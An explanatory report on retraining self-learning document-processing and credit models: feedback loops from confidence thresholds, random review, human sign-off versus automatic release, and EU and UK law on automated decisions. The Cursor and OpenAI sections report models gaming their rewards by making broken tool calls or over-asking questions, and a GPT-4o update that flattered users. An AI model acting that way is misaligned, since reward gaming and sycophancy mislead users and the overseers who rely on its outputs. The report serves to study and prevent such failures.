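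Releasing a new version to a small share of invoices limits the damage it can do. If it handles 5% of invoices and misreads the date on every invoice from a supplier that sends 400 a month, about 20 go wrong instead of 400. But ordinary errors take longer to detect with a small share. At 80% coverage, about 400 of the new version's invoices would skip review each month. Even if someone checked them all, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would mean about eight errors instead of four, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

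Rollback restores the previous version of the model, and the firm has to restore that version's confidence threshold with it. Rollback doesn't recover payments already made, and it leaves the faulty version's outputs in the store of past cases, where they may be used in the next training run. The firm can remove these outputs only if it recorded which version produced each one.

### What the platforms do by default

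In current document-processing products, a person usually chooses the training examples and starts the release. UiPath's *Retrain extractors* states that documents corrected by reviewers enter the training set only after someone confirms them, and that this person can exclude bad examples. After retraining, the user can create a new version and compare its performance, according to UiPath's overview of the feature. UiPath made this way of training generally available on 5 August 2025 (*Document Understanding release notes*, 2025).

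In Microsoft's AI Builder, the user similarly selects documents from the feedback store, marks the right values and retrains the model, according to Microsoft's *Continuously improve your model (preview)*. The model becomes available for live use when the user selects "Publish", according to Microsoft's *Train and publish your document processing model*.

UiPath's older product can retrain and update its model without a person. A firm schedules an export of corrected documents every 7 to 60 days, followed by a training run, and can switch on automatic updating. This option is off by default and has no release test. UiPath warns that the new version goes live even if its accuracy score has not improved, and that a version with a better overall score may still be worse on a field the business depends on. The newer product seems to have dropped the schedule. In December, adarsh_kotagiri (2025)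 asked on UiPath's forum whether it could update itself as the older one did, and another user replied that this was currently a limitation. A forum reply is weak evidence, but it agrees with the manual, which describes people choosing the documents.

General machine-learning platforms leave more of the decision to the firm. In Amazon's SageMaker, a new model version starts with the status "PendingManualApproval", according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. With Amazon's project templates, changing this to "Approved" starts the release, and changing an approved version to "Rejected" brings back the latest version that still has approval. Despite the word "manual", a firm can write code that sets the status from a test result, so an auditor who finds "Approved" in a log still has to check whether a person or a script approved the version. C3 AI likewise describes a challenger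 model that runs in shadow mode and, once it beats the live model, either alerts a user to promote it or takes over automatically.

### How the threshold distorts the training data

A confidence threshold determines which cases people review, and therefore which cases get human labels. In the invoice example, reviewers who catch 80% of errors leave 84 wrong labels among the 2,000 invoices they review each month, and the other 8,000 invoices get no human label.

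Since 99% of those 8,000 unreviewed outputs are correct, the firm may treat them all as correct. It then has 10,000 training examples, 164 of which have wrong labels. Of these, 80 are the model's own confident errors, which it now learns as right answers, and 84 are model errors that a reviewer accepted. If reviewers add no errors themselves, every wrong label matches the old model's answer.

These errors spoil the release test as well as the training if the firm tests new versions on the same records. A version that repeats all 164 errors and gets everything else right would score 100%, while a version that makes no mistakes would score 98.4%. A rule that automatically releases the higher-scoring version would release the one that repeats the errors.

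Training only on the 2,000 reviewed invoices keeps the 80 confident errors out of the training data, but these invoices are mostly unusual or hard to read, so they include few examples of ordinary work. They also include no corrections for errors above the threshold, so the model can't learn to stop making them. If April's wrongly coded invoices all score 0.99, even an online model receives no correction from them.

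The problem is harder for lenders, because they can't find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. An accounts department can at least go back to an unreviewed invoice and read the right value off the page.

### How errors feed on themselves

Each round of retraining on wrong labels can raise a model's confidence scores for its mistakes. Suppose the model reads a supplier's delivery date as the invoice date, with a score of 0.79, and the reviewer misses the error. Retraining then treats the wrong date as correct, which raises the score for similar invoices. Once they score 0.98, they skip review, and the firm can no longer catch the error at that stage. Adam and colleagues call this process error amplification, and note that accuracy can appear stable or even improve when the firm measures it against the corrupted labels.

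Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, measured such a loop on photographs. They started with 20,000 photos that humans had labelled for the activity and the people taking part. In each round they added 5,000 photos, some labelled by the current model and the rest by humans, and trained a new model on the whole collection. For activities in which about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half.

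The loop was much weaker in a second experiment, on pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the training set grew, so a firm that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

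Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on the damage. Let m be the number of new human labels in each round, k the number of new model labels, and δ the most by which a newly trained model exaggerates a pattern in its training data. If δ doesn't grow as data accumulate, the total exaggeration never exceeds

((m + k)/m) δ.

The factor is 5 when 80% of the labels come from the model, and 2 when 50% do. The limit is useful only when δ is small. In the photo experiment, the first model exaggerated by 20 points, so a factor of 5 puts the limit at 100 points, which is too high to rule anything out.

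Model outputs also make up 80% of the invoice firm's labels, but the firm can't use the factor of 5 directly because the formula assumes that human and model labels come from the same mix of cases. The firm's threshold sends doubtful cases to people, which should weaken the loop for ambiguous invoices. But confident errors never get a human label, so m is zero for them and the formula sets no limit.

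Retraining can make a model worse if its own errors have altered the records it learns from. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated yearly updates to a model that predicts death, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. They assumed that a wrong prediction of death leads doctors to stop treatment, so the patient dies and the prediction is recorded as correct. The updated model did better than one left unchanged since 1997 when the records were clean, but worse when its own errors had altered them.

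Online updates from only the newest cases produced the steepest rise in false alarms. Retraining on all the data, including the original records, was among the safest methods. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst, although earlier research had found it best for adapting to a new record system. A firm that discards old data to keep up with drift may strengthen a feedback loop. In one test, false alarms increased while AUC stayed stable, so the model would have passed a release test based on AUC.

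These simulations assume that doctors always follow the model. When the simulated doctors followed it only some of the time, false alarms generally rose more slowly. Evidence from a live system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch, in use at a Toronto hospital since 2020, warns staff when a patient may deteriorate. If the warning helps them save the patient, the record looks like a false alarm, and a retrained model may learn not to warn staff in similar cases. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting loss of calibration in general terms. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied 100 consecutive CHARTwatch warnings and used the results to simulate retraining. This feedback loop reduced AUC by less than 2% at each retraining,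 but the losses added up.

### Breaking the loop with random review

Random review gives confident errors a chance of receiving a human label. Adam and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels in the hospital data. One used a stricter threshold, which removed errors close to the cut-off, and the other corrected a random half of the errors. At the first update both left about the same number of wrong labels, but the model with random corrections deteriorated considerably less. This was a simulation of deaths in hospital, so the size of the benefit may differ for invoices. The reason for the benefit should still apply, because a threshold leaves the most confident errors untouched in both settings.

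Adding a few random checks to the training data is not enough to correct a model's mistake if the unchecked outputs stay in. In the earlier audit example, the model misreads one supplier's date on 400 invoices, and a random sample of 300 unreviewed invoices includes about 15 of them. If the firm corrects those 15 and keeps the model's outputs for the rest, the training data will contain about 15 correct dates and 385 wrong ones, and the model will probably keep making the mistake.

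The firm can instead leave the 7,700 unchecked outputs out of training and give each checked invoice a weight of about 27, since the 300 checked invoices represent 8,000. All the remaining examples from that supplier are correct, and their weights add up to about 400. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, removing the model's labels makes k zero, so the factor falls to 1 and exaggeration does not build up from round to round. The drawback is a smaller training set, in which one odd invoice counts 27 times and rare errors may be missing. The firm can add its original hand-labelled examples to make up for some of the lost data.

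Software that searches for bad labels is a poor substitute for human review. Adam and colleagues tested three such methods in 2022, and none found these errors better than chance on a set of credit data. In both of their studies, leaving out every new case in which the model had predicted the outcome at risk worked better than leaving out only the low-confidence ones. This supports dropping all unreviewed outputs rather than keeping those with the highest confidence scores.

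After an audit, the developers of a tool that ranks job applications changed how it selects CVs for reviewers to label (*Prioritize, Don't Decide*, 2026). It had selected the CVs it was least certain about, much as a confidence threshold does. It now rotates through four score bands and selects from the middle two twice as often as from the highest and lowest, so reviewers also label some CVs with very high and very low scores.

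A firm that samples by band has to correct for this when it measures overall accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it can draw cases at random within each band and weight each band's accuracy by its share of all cases. If 80% of invoices score high, and checks find 99% of those and 79% of the rest correct, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79, or 95%. The estimate is valid even if the scores are badly calibrated, because they are only used to sort cases into bands. The firm should keep some of the checked invoices out of training and use them to test the next release, since testing on invoices the model has learned from would overstate its accuracy.

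## Should a retrained model go live without human sign-off?

Medical regulators faced this question before most firms did. A regulator that has tested a learning system and found it safe can allow only the tested version or let the system keep changing as new data arrive. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) call this the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. They accept that much of machine learning's potential benefit comes from its ability to change. But they also warn that small, often unrecognised updates can cause "large and costly mistakes", according to *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, a summary by INSEAD, the business school where two of them worked.

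Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *When machine learning goes off the rails*, ask whether a company should let its products evolve by themselves or lock its models and update them periodically. They also ask when and how often a company that locks its models should update them.

Locking a model doesn't determine who approves its updates, since an automatic job can replace a locked model every Sunday without sign-off. Babic and colleagues argue that focusing on the choice between locked and adaptive models overlooks the main risks, which include changes in the incoming cases and in the right answers to them. Either change can make a locked model perform worse, so they ask regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring. How much a firm gains from frequent updates depends on how fast an unchanged model gets worse and whether retraining improves it.

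### How fast models decay

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on each of 32 sets of dated records covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and used it to make predictions for a later date. Error grew as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset, even though the researchers had left out records with sudden jumps.

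The pattern varied widely. Some models stayed accurate for years while the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that a change in the data doesn't by itself show that a model needs retraining. A firm has to measure the model's errors, which requires checked cases. All of these models forecast numbers, so the 91% is a better guide to software that predicts late payments than to software that reads the total on an invoice.

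A model can also decay within months. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. In 52 weeks, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A second version, retrained every 13 weeks, recovered much of its accuracy each time. By contrast, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested forecasts of computer load on 16 series of measurements and found no general gradual decline. On one machine, the load changed drastically and later returned to its old pattern. A model retrained only on the unusual weeks would probably have been wrong again once the old pattern returned.

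*Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes live experiments at the travel company Booking.com on models that had no retraining schedule. Some customers got the existing model and others got a simple, cheap substitute. In most cases the substitute did no worse, although the models had beaten such substitutes when they were new. The company did not compare the old models with retrained versions, so the experiments show that most of the models had lost their advantage, but not that retraining would have restored it.

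### When retraining helps and when it harms

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for maintaining a model that predicts loan defaults. They used records of 1.35 million loans and tested each policy on loans issued from 2010 to 2018. AUC measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. The last column is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUC and in calibration error, so a lower number means a steadier model.

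| Policy | Times retrained | AUC | Calibration error | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0 | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 9 | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Update when drift and errors pass set limits | 1 | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The model ranked borrowers best when it was retrained every year, but a single well-timed retraining with two recalibrations achieved about three fifths of the gain. Recalibrating every year made scores match outcomes better on average but made the model less stable, perhaps because each correction reflected random variation in that year's data.

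These results are tentative because the preprint covers only one dataset and the differences in steadiness could easily be due to chance. Rahman and Tabassum chose the limits for the fourth policy by comparing results on the same nine years, which a lender can't do in advance. The test also assumes that lenders quickly find out which loans default. The model for 2015 learns from loans issued up to the end of 2014, when a real lender would not yet know which of the newest borrowers would default.

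Retraining on a fixed schedule can make a model worse. In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026), evenly spaced retraining gave worse forecasts than no retraining on four of eight datasets. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats each retraining as a decision under uncertainty. Its method forecasts how well the current model and possible future ones would perform, and accounts for the uncertainty in those forecasts. According to the paper, few studies directly address when to retrain, although the problem is common in industry.

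Retraining a model can help even when it learns from its own outputs. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) found that models retrained on a selection of their own predictions generally did better than models that were never updated, and that correcting suspect labels helped further. The feedback loops described earlier are therefore a risk, but they are not inevitable.

The studies support retraining a model when checked cases show more errors, and they give strong reason to test every new version against the old one. None of them compares human approval with automatic release, so on that question there are only arguments and a few well-documented cases.

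### The case for automatic release

Waiting for approval costs money when the live model is wrong. Suppose the April renumbering of accounts makes the model miscode 400 invoices a month, and the firm has relabelled enough examples to train a new version. Each day of delay adds about 13 miscoded invoices. If each one costs $100, waiting a week for an absent approver costs the firm about $9,300.

But the old model doesn't have to keep deciding these cases in the meantime. If the old account numbers are no longer valid, a fixed rule can send a clerk every invoice booked to one of them. At 120 seconds each, the 93 invoices that arrive in a week take about three hours. Delay is a strong argument against sign-off only where a firm has no such fallback, for example in a service that has to answer customers immediately. Firms can also shorten the delay by naming a deputy approver.

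A second argument is that tests cover far more cases than a person can. A release test can run a new version on 10,000 past invoices overnight. If a new fault affects 1% of invoices, the test will include about 100 examples, while an approver who reads 100 invoices has a 37% chance of seeing none. People also tire of routine approvals. After 50 good versions, an approver has reason to expect another, just as a reviewer does after a run of correct invoices. Automation bias therefore probably affects sign-off too, although the experiments on it tested people reviewing single outputs.

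This is a good argument against using approvers as slow testers. But a test with 10,000 cases misses the same errors as a test with 100 if the stored answers came from the old model or the test doesn't measure what went wrong. An approver is more useful for asking where the answers came from, which suppliers the new version handles worse, and what the tests leave out.

### The case for sign-off

Bad data are the most obvious reason to have a person check a retrained model before release, but an automatic alarm can catch some data failures sooner. At Booking.com, one of the data sources behind a tool that suggests departure airports failed, and the tool began suggesting only the most popular airport. Three teams shared responsibility for the tool and its data, and Castelli and colleagues blame gaps in ownership and monitoring for the damage. An alarm on the share of suggestions going to one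 airport would have caught the problem sooner than an approver, because the fault was in the live data, not in a new version of the model.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to catch automatically. A dishonest clerk could change the bank account on a few dozen invoices from one supplier so that the next version of the model learns the wrong account. Each change would look like an ordinary correction. A rule that compares accounts with the supplier register would stop this fraud more reliably than a person would. Sign-off helps with manipulation that no rule covers, but only if the approver sees what has changed in the training data as well as the accuracy score.

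Feedback loops raise the same difficulty because accuracy can improve while bias grows, as Taori and Hashimoto found. A release test that requires each version to be at least as accurate as the last could therefore pass a more biased one, and so could a human approver who looked only at accuracy. Either way, the remedy is to test the model on independently checked cases.

Sign-off has a clearer advantage when the tests don't measure what the firm wants. Suppose a new version books every unclear repair to the most common account. Its accuracy may rise, but the finance department can no longer see what the firm spends on its older buildings. Someone who uses those accounts would notice, and the firm could then add a test for rare accounts. Supporters of automatic release can fairly reply that most objections can be turned into tests this way, but a person has to raise the objection first.

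Sign-off also makes a particular person answerable for a version, but this helps little if that person can't judge it. Castelli and colleagues found that some teams at Booking.com did not know they owned certain systems, and that some systems had passed automatically to a senior manager with no technical background. A firm that releases versions automatically can also make someone responsible for the tests, the monitoring and the decision to stop. In either case, that person needs the knowledge and the authority to say no.

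### A public authority that refuses online learning

The Danish Business Authority registers companies and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. Its models check documents for things such as signatures, mistakes and signs of fraud. For *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Asatiani, Malo and colleagues interviewed its staff between 2018 and 2020. A team leader told them that the authority had deliberately rejected online learning and accepted that a model "will not become smart until we retrain it".

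Its main reason is control over the training data. A model that learns from every incoming case may pick up bias or overfit, which means mistaking accidental features of recent cases for general rules. The DBA also has to justify its decisions. When it dissolves a company, the owner can take it to court, and the DBA must document its reasons.

Retraining at the DBA takes a lot of staff time. Data scientists meet regularly with case workers, the officials who handle the files, to discuss new kinds of data and how well each model performs. Case workers evaluate the models and help retrain them, and a steering committee decides which models go live and when. A model can become outdated between retrainings. If its output becomes useless, case workers can "mute" it, and the data scientists then take it down and retrain it. Case workers can also move the thresholds of some models themselves.

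The interviews suggest what the authority gains from this effort. One case worker said that training a model and seeing the result had helped him understand it. Another said his team wanted a model to point out suspicious areas they had not thought of, while other departments wanted more cases exactly like the last one. Years earlier many bakeries had committed fraud, but the fraud had since moved to other trades. A release test made up of old cases would have favoured a model that kept picking out bakeries.

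An outside evaluator also found a fault by giving the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, which the model classified as a signed document. The DBA then added a filter that rejects images of anything other than documents. A test set drawn from past submissions would probably not include such a picture.

The authority can tolerate outdated models because a case worker checks every decision that its public-facing models suggest. An old model therefore wastes staff time before it harms a company. At the invoice firm, 8,000 invoices a month skip review, so it would need to retrain sooner or raise its threshold. The study covers only one public body and could not follow the long-term effects, and the DBA half funded the post of one of the researchers, a doctoral student. The study explains why a careful organisation chose periodic retraining but does not measure whether that choice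 led to fewer errors.

### A software firm that can release every five hours

Cursor, which makes programming software, took the opposite approach. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer, a model that writes and edits code. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward.

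Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts the model to increase those rewards. Automatic tests then check the new version for serious losses in quality. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The process takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

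Speed matters because the method works best when the model in training is the same one that produced the data, or nearly the same. With older data, Cursor expects a greater risk that training will push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. The company also prefers real users to simulated ones because it finds people much harder to simulate than computers.

In a comparison on live users, the method improved Composer 1.5 on three measures. The share of edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself and gave no sample sizes or margins of error. They also measure user behaviour, which is close to what the reward measures.

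The post describes two faults that this kind of training produced. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls, so a broken call never earned a bad score. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second fault was harder to see. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

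Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such faults easier to find, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for code, where Composer gets a reaction within an hour and the programmer can reject a bad edit. It would be much less true of invoices. If a supplier complains about a missing payment after 30 days, a firm that released a version every five hours would have gone through 144 versions. The firm would struggle to find out which version caused the fault, and later versions would have trained on the faulty version's results.

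The post doesn't say whether a person approves each version. "We deploy" could mean that an engineer checks the test results or that software does everything. At full speed there would be about 34 versions a week, and reviewing each for two hours would take 67 hours, more than one person's working week. People clearly supervise the process, since they found both faults and rewrote the reward, but supervising the process is different from signing off on each version.

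### When people approved a bad version

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short release reached many people.

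OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

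Before release, OpenAI put the new version through automatic tests, safety tests, a trial on a small number of users, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It chose to release the update, and now calls that the wrong decision.

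Human approval therefore failed to stop a harmful version. But only the hands-on testers gave any warning, though they were mostly worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was giving the automatic tests and the user trial more weight than the testers' concerns. A fully automatic process with the same tests would also have released the update, but without any warning.

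The user trial was also a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users were pleased, which training had already partly rewarded. The same could happen in an accounts department if a firm rewards its model whenever clerks accept a suggestion, then tests new versions by their acceptance rate. A version that produces plausible errors may do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI noticed the problem after two days of monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to explicitly approve model behaviour before every launch and to block launches over doubts it can't quantify, even when the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

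One failure can't show how often sign-off works, because versions that approvers stop rarely become public. It does show that a firm should decide beforehand what approvers may do when they doubt a release. If good test results always override doubts, the approver has no real decision to make. A firm could let any tester hold a release for a day while someone looks for examples of the suspected fault. If no examples are found, the release goes ahead.

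### Approving the procedure in advance

A firm can approve the procedure for producing new versions of a model, then let each version that follows it go live automatically. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) support this idea for medicine in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, hoping it will allow rapid improvement without putting patients at risk. The United States has a scheme of this kind for medical devices. Babic and colleagues are less enthusiastic about advance plans and want regulators to put more effort into monitoring how a system performs.

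For the invoice firm, the procedure could state which corrections may enter the training data, how much accuracy each field may lose, how many invoices a new version handles at first, and when the software must restore the previous version. The model would still be self-learning because new versions go live without individual sign-off, but a person would have approved the rules.

Approving a training process instead of each new model is risky because the process itself may be faulty. Cursor's rule for discarding broken tool calls was part of its training process, so every version trained that way would have had the same incentive. Approval should therefore lapse whenever someone changes the data sources, the labels, the reward or the tests. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed new approval for the whole process when it decided to train on thumbs-up ratings.

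The tests also need updating, as the renumbered accounts showed. Castelli and colleagues observe that keeping systems built on ready-made language models current means updating the evaluation data more than the training data.

### Limiting how far a version may change

Another compromise is to release small changes automatically and send large ones to a person. The firm can count the disagreements between the two versions in shadow mode. If they disagree on fewer than 50 of 10,000 invoices, say, the new version goes live. Otherwise, someone reviews the disagreements first. After the April renumbering, even a correct new version would exceed the limit, which is reasonable because a person should confirm that the new account numbers are right.

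Large changes also affect the rest of the process. Rahman and Tabassum point out that a sudden shift in a lender's scores may force its risk committee to approve new cut-offs, even if the model has improved.

Small losses can add up. If each weekly version is allowed to lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, a year of releases can lose 5.2 points, enough to raise a 5% error rate to 10.2%. The firm can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one a person approved, as well as with the live one. A count of disagreements also gives every disagreement the same weight, so each important field needs its own limit. For bank accounts, that limit may well be zero.

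OpenAI concluded that it should not treat any launch as small, because its changes had looked harmless individually. A small average difference can also hide a large one for a few users. Limits on how much a model's outputs may change work best for outputs that a firm can compare exactly, such as dates and account codes, and less well for free text.

### Requiring sign-off where errors are costly or surface late

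A firm can work out roughly when sign-off is worth its cost. Let b be the chance that a version is harmful although it passed its tests, a the chance that the approver stops such a version, h the loss for each day it is live, and n the number of days before anyone notices. If K is the cost of the approver's time and of delaying good versions, sign-off pays when

b × a × h × n > K.

Suppose 2% of versions that pass the tests are harmful, the approver stops half of them, and each approval costs $300 in time and delay. A fault that spoils 400 invoices a month costs about $1,333 a day. If the firm would notice the fault within a day, sign-off prevents an average of $13 in losses per version. If the firm would take 60 days to notice, sign-off prevents an average of $800. Sign-off breaks even if the fault would take about 23 days to notice.

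These numbers are invented, but a firm can estimate its own. Its record of rollbacks gives a rough estimate of b. It can measure a by occasionally giving the approver a version with a known fault, just as it can plant errors to test its reviewers.

Errors that surface late are a problem for approvers too. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after it enters use, describes outcome labels that arrive late or are biased. Until the right answers are known, neither a test nor a person can check the new version against them. A firm that buys houses at prices suggested by a model may learn only on resale that it paid too much. *Predictive models can lose the plot* (Glaser, Omidvar and Safavi, 2023) uses the property company Zillow's house-buying business, launched in 2018, as an example of how algorithms can fail when conditions change. An approver can still question the data and the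 assumptions, but the firm should also release new versions slowly and keep the old one running for comparison.

Applied to an accounts department and a lender, this reasoning might lead to the following rules.

| Task | Cost of an error | When it usually surfaces | Release of new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending emails to the right team | Low | Within hours, when the team sends it back | Automatic after tests |
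| Reading product descriptions | Low | Often never, with little harm | Automatic after tests |
| Booking costs to accounts | Moderate | At month-end or in an audit | Automatic for small changes, sign-off for large ones |
| Identifying the supplier to pay | High | After the payment | Sign-off |
| Deciding on credit | High | After months or years, or never for refused applicants | Sign-off and slow release |

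Booking.com holds critical systems to higher standards for testing, monitoring and retraining than experimental ones. It classes a system as critical if it brings in more than 1% of yearly revenue, if more than four teams or products depend on it, if it is among the busiest third, or if it is strategically important. These criteria measure how much a system matters to the business, so a firm that used them to decide on sign-off would also have to consider how much damage an error could do and how long it could go unnoticed. A rarely used model that approves large refunds could meet none of these criteria and still need human sign-off.

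The rules also depend on whether one model reads every field on the invoice. If it does, a new version that reads product descriptions better may also identify suppliers differently. The firm then has to apply the strictest rule to the whole model, or use separate models for the fields where mistakes are expensive.

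## What do laws and regulators require of review and model updates?

Laws on automated decisions protect people, so they mostly don't apply to invoices. If a model pays a supplier the wrong amount, ordinary contract and accounting law apply, as they would if a clerk had made the mistake. For decisions such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application, several laws require human review or give the person affected a right to it. They regulate retraining much less, and none of the rules below requires a lender to have a named person approve each new version of its credit model.

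As of December 2026, some of these rules are binding, some are only guidance, and some have not yet taken effect.

### When EU law counts a decision as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has been binding since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

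A firm may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A lender can therefore involve a person before the decision, or justify the automation and offer human intervention afterwards.

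The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, such a reviewer is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds, as a former Cigna employee described, would not meet this standard. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the authorities interpret the law.

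In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to rule on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, claimed trade secrecy for the rest, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

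The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

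Under this binding ruling, having someone at the bank sign off doesn't by itself take the score out of Article 22. The court set no figure for "strongly", but a lender can measure how often its reviewers depart from the score. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off. If reviewers still approve 200 of them, the score is one consideration among several, but if they approve only four, it in effect determines the decision. This is true even if the score is very accurate, because the test concerns its influence.

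A confidence score usually describes how reliable the software's output is, not the person the output concerns. If software reads an applicant's salary from a payslip with a confidence of 0.97, the score applies to the reading. In a model that predicts default, one number can describe both the applicant and the model's confidence. A firm that treats a predicted risk near 0 or 1 as a confident output, and acts on it without review, is using the same number to judge the applicant and to decide whether anyone looks at the case.

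Article 22 may change, but the existing text applies until a new one becomes law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting a firm rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal is part of a wider package of changes to data law. The member states have agreed a negotiating position on the package, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament were to begin once its members had agreed their own position.

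### Human oversight under the AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, which applies to each decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of the system. It requires the developers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

As adopted in 2024, the article says that the people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
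- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case,
- stop the system.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. It does not set a share of errors they must catch or require a person to check every output. It does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

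An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include judging people's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, choosing job applicants and deciding on public benefits. The list does not include invoice processing or software that detects financial fraud. The entry for private insurers covers assessing risks and setting prices, so software that only decides whether to pay a claim appears to fall outside it.

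Software used for a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a narrow procedural task. The preamble's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents. A tool that only copies figures from payslips into a loan application could therefore avoid the label, but one that also profiles the applicant, for example by predicting how reliable they are, could not.

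Article 14 is already law, but its duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

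Systems already in use on the relevant date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover the model's decisions.

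### British and Californian definitions of human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been binding since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. It also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts.

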